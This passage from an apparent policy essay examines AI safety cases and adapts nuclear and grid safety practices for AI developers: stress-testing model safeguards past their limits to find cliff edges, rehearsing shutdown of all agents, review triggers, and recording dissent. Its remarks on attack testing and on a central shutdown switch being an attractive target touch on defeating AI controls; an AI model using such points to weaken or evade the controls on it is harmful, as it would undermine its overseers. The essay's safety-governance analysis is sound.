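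Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for borrowing too little from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. If developers adopt the name but not the methods, the record of safety cases in those fields is no reason to trust those for AI. The result can be "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think this also explains why the AI researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

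### Practices that work without a known frequency

Some practices from nuclear plants and power grids are useful even when nobody can say how likely a hazard is. AI developers could check whether safety drops sharply just past their stated limits, prepare fallbacks that work whatever the cause of a failure, decide in advance what would lead them to reopen the analysis, and record dissent.

Testers can look for a cliff edge by going past the limit step by step, as in Europe's stress tests. Suppose a developer has tested a model's safeguards against attackers who make 100 attempts. Testers could then allow 200 attempts, and then 400. If the attackers' success rate rises from 1 to 2 to 4 percent, the safeguards weaken gradually. If it rises from 1 to 2 to 60 percent, the developer has found a cliff edge without having to know how many attackers there are. These tests take computing power and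 specialists' time, and attack tools built for them could leak. The method also works only where testers can rank conditions from mild to severe.

Fallbacks are needed when prevention fails, but Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. Mengesha recommends robust decision-making, in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures instead of first agreeing on a forecast. For example, a developer could rehearse shutting down all its agents in response to either an attack or a faulty update. Mengesha also proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to given scenarios.

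A company that maintains a fallback pays for idle equipment, staff and drills, while most of the benefit goes to others, so each company is tempted to leave the work to someone else. A fallback can also create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it should make a system less tightly connected, and a central switch that can stop every agent would be an attractive target for attackers.

A set trigger for review would have helped at Fukushima Daiichi, where nothing obliged TEPCO to protect the plant while it waited for outside experts to assess its tsunami calculation. A trigger can be a date, a new finding or an incident, and it should come with rules for what happens until the review is finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adopts the safety-engineering view that organisations can often avoid catastrophes by learning from near-misses, so a near-miss is an obvious trigger. According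 to GAO, the NRC has had a process for reviewing new information about natural hazards since 2017, but Bloomberg reports that the commissioners rejected their staff's proposal to make owners update their assessments periodically.

The main drawback of triggers is false alarms. If a developer watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 64 percent. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while triggers that are not sensitive enough let harm build up. The indicators also need steady funding, or monitoring becomes occasional.

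Later reviewers can use recorded dissent to see which assumptions to examine first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe. But Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers repeatedly warned about the cold and were overruled. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Two of the NRC's commissioners had all three in 2019, but their written dissents still did not change the rule on portable equipment.

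Dissent slows decisions, and a written record of it can be used in court. TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation became central to the lawsuits against its former executives, and another company might conclude that it is safer not to ask its engineers for such a number. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal risk for responsible developers. Companies will accept this argument only if courts are more lenient towards managers who recorded an objection and answered it than towards those who prevented it from being recorded.
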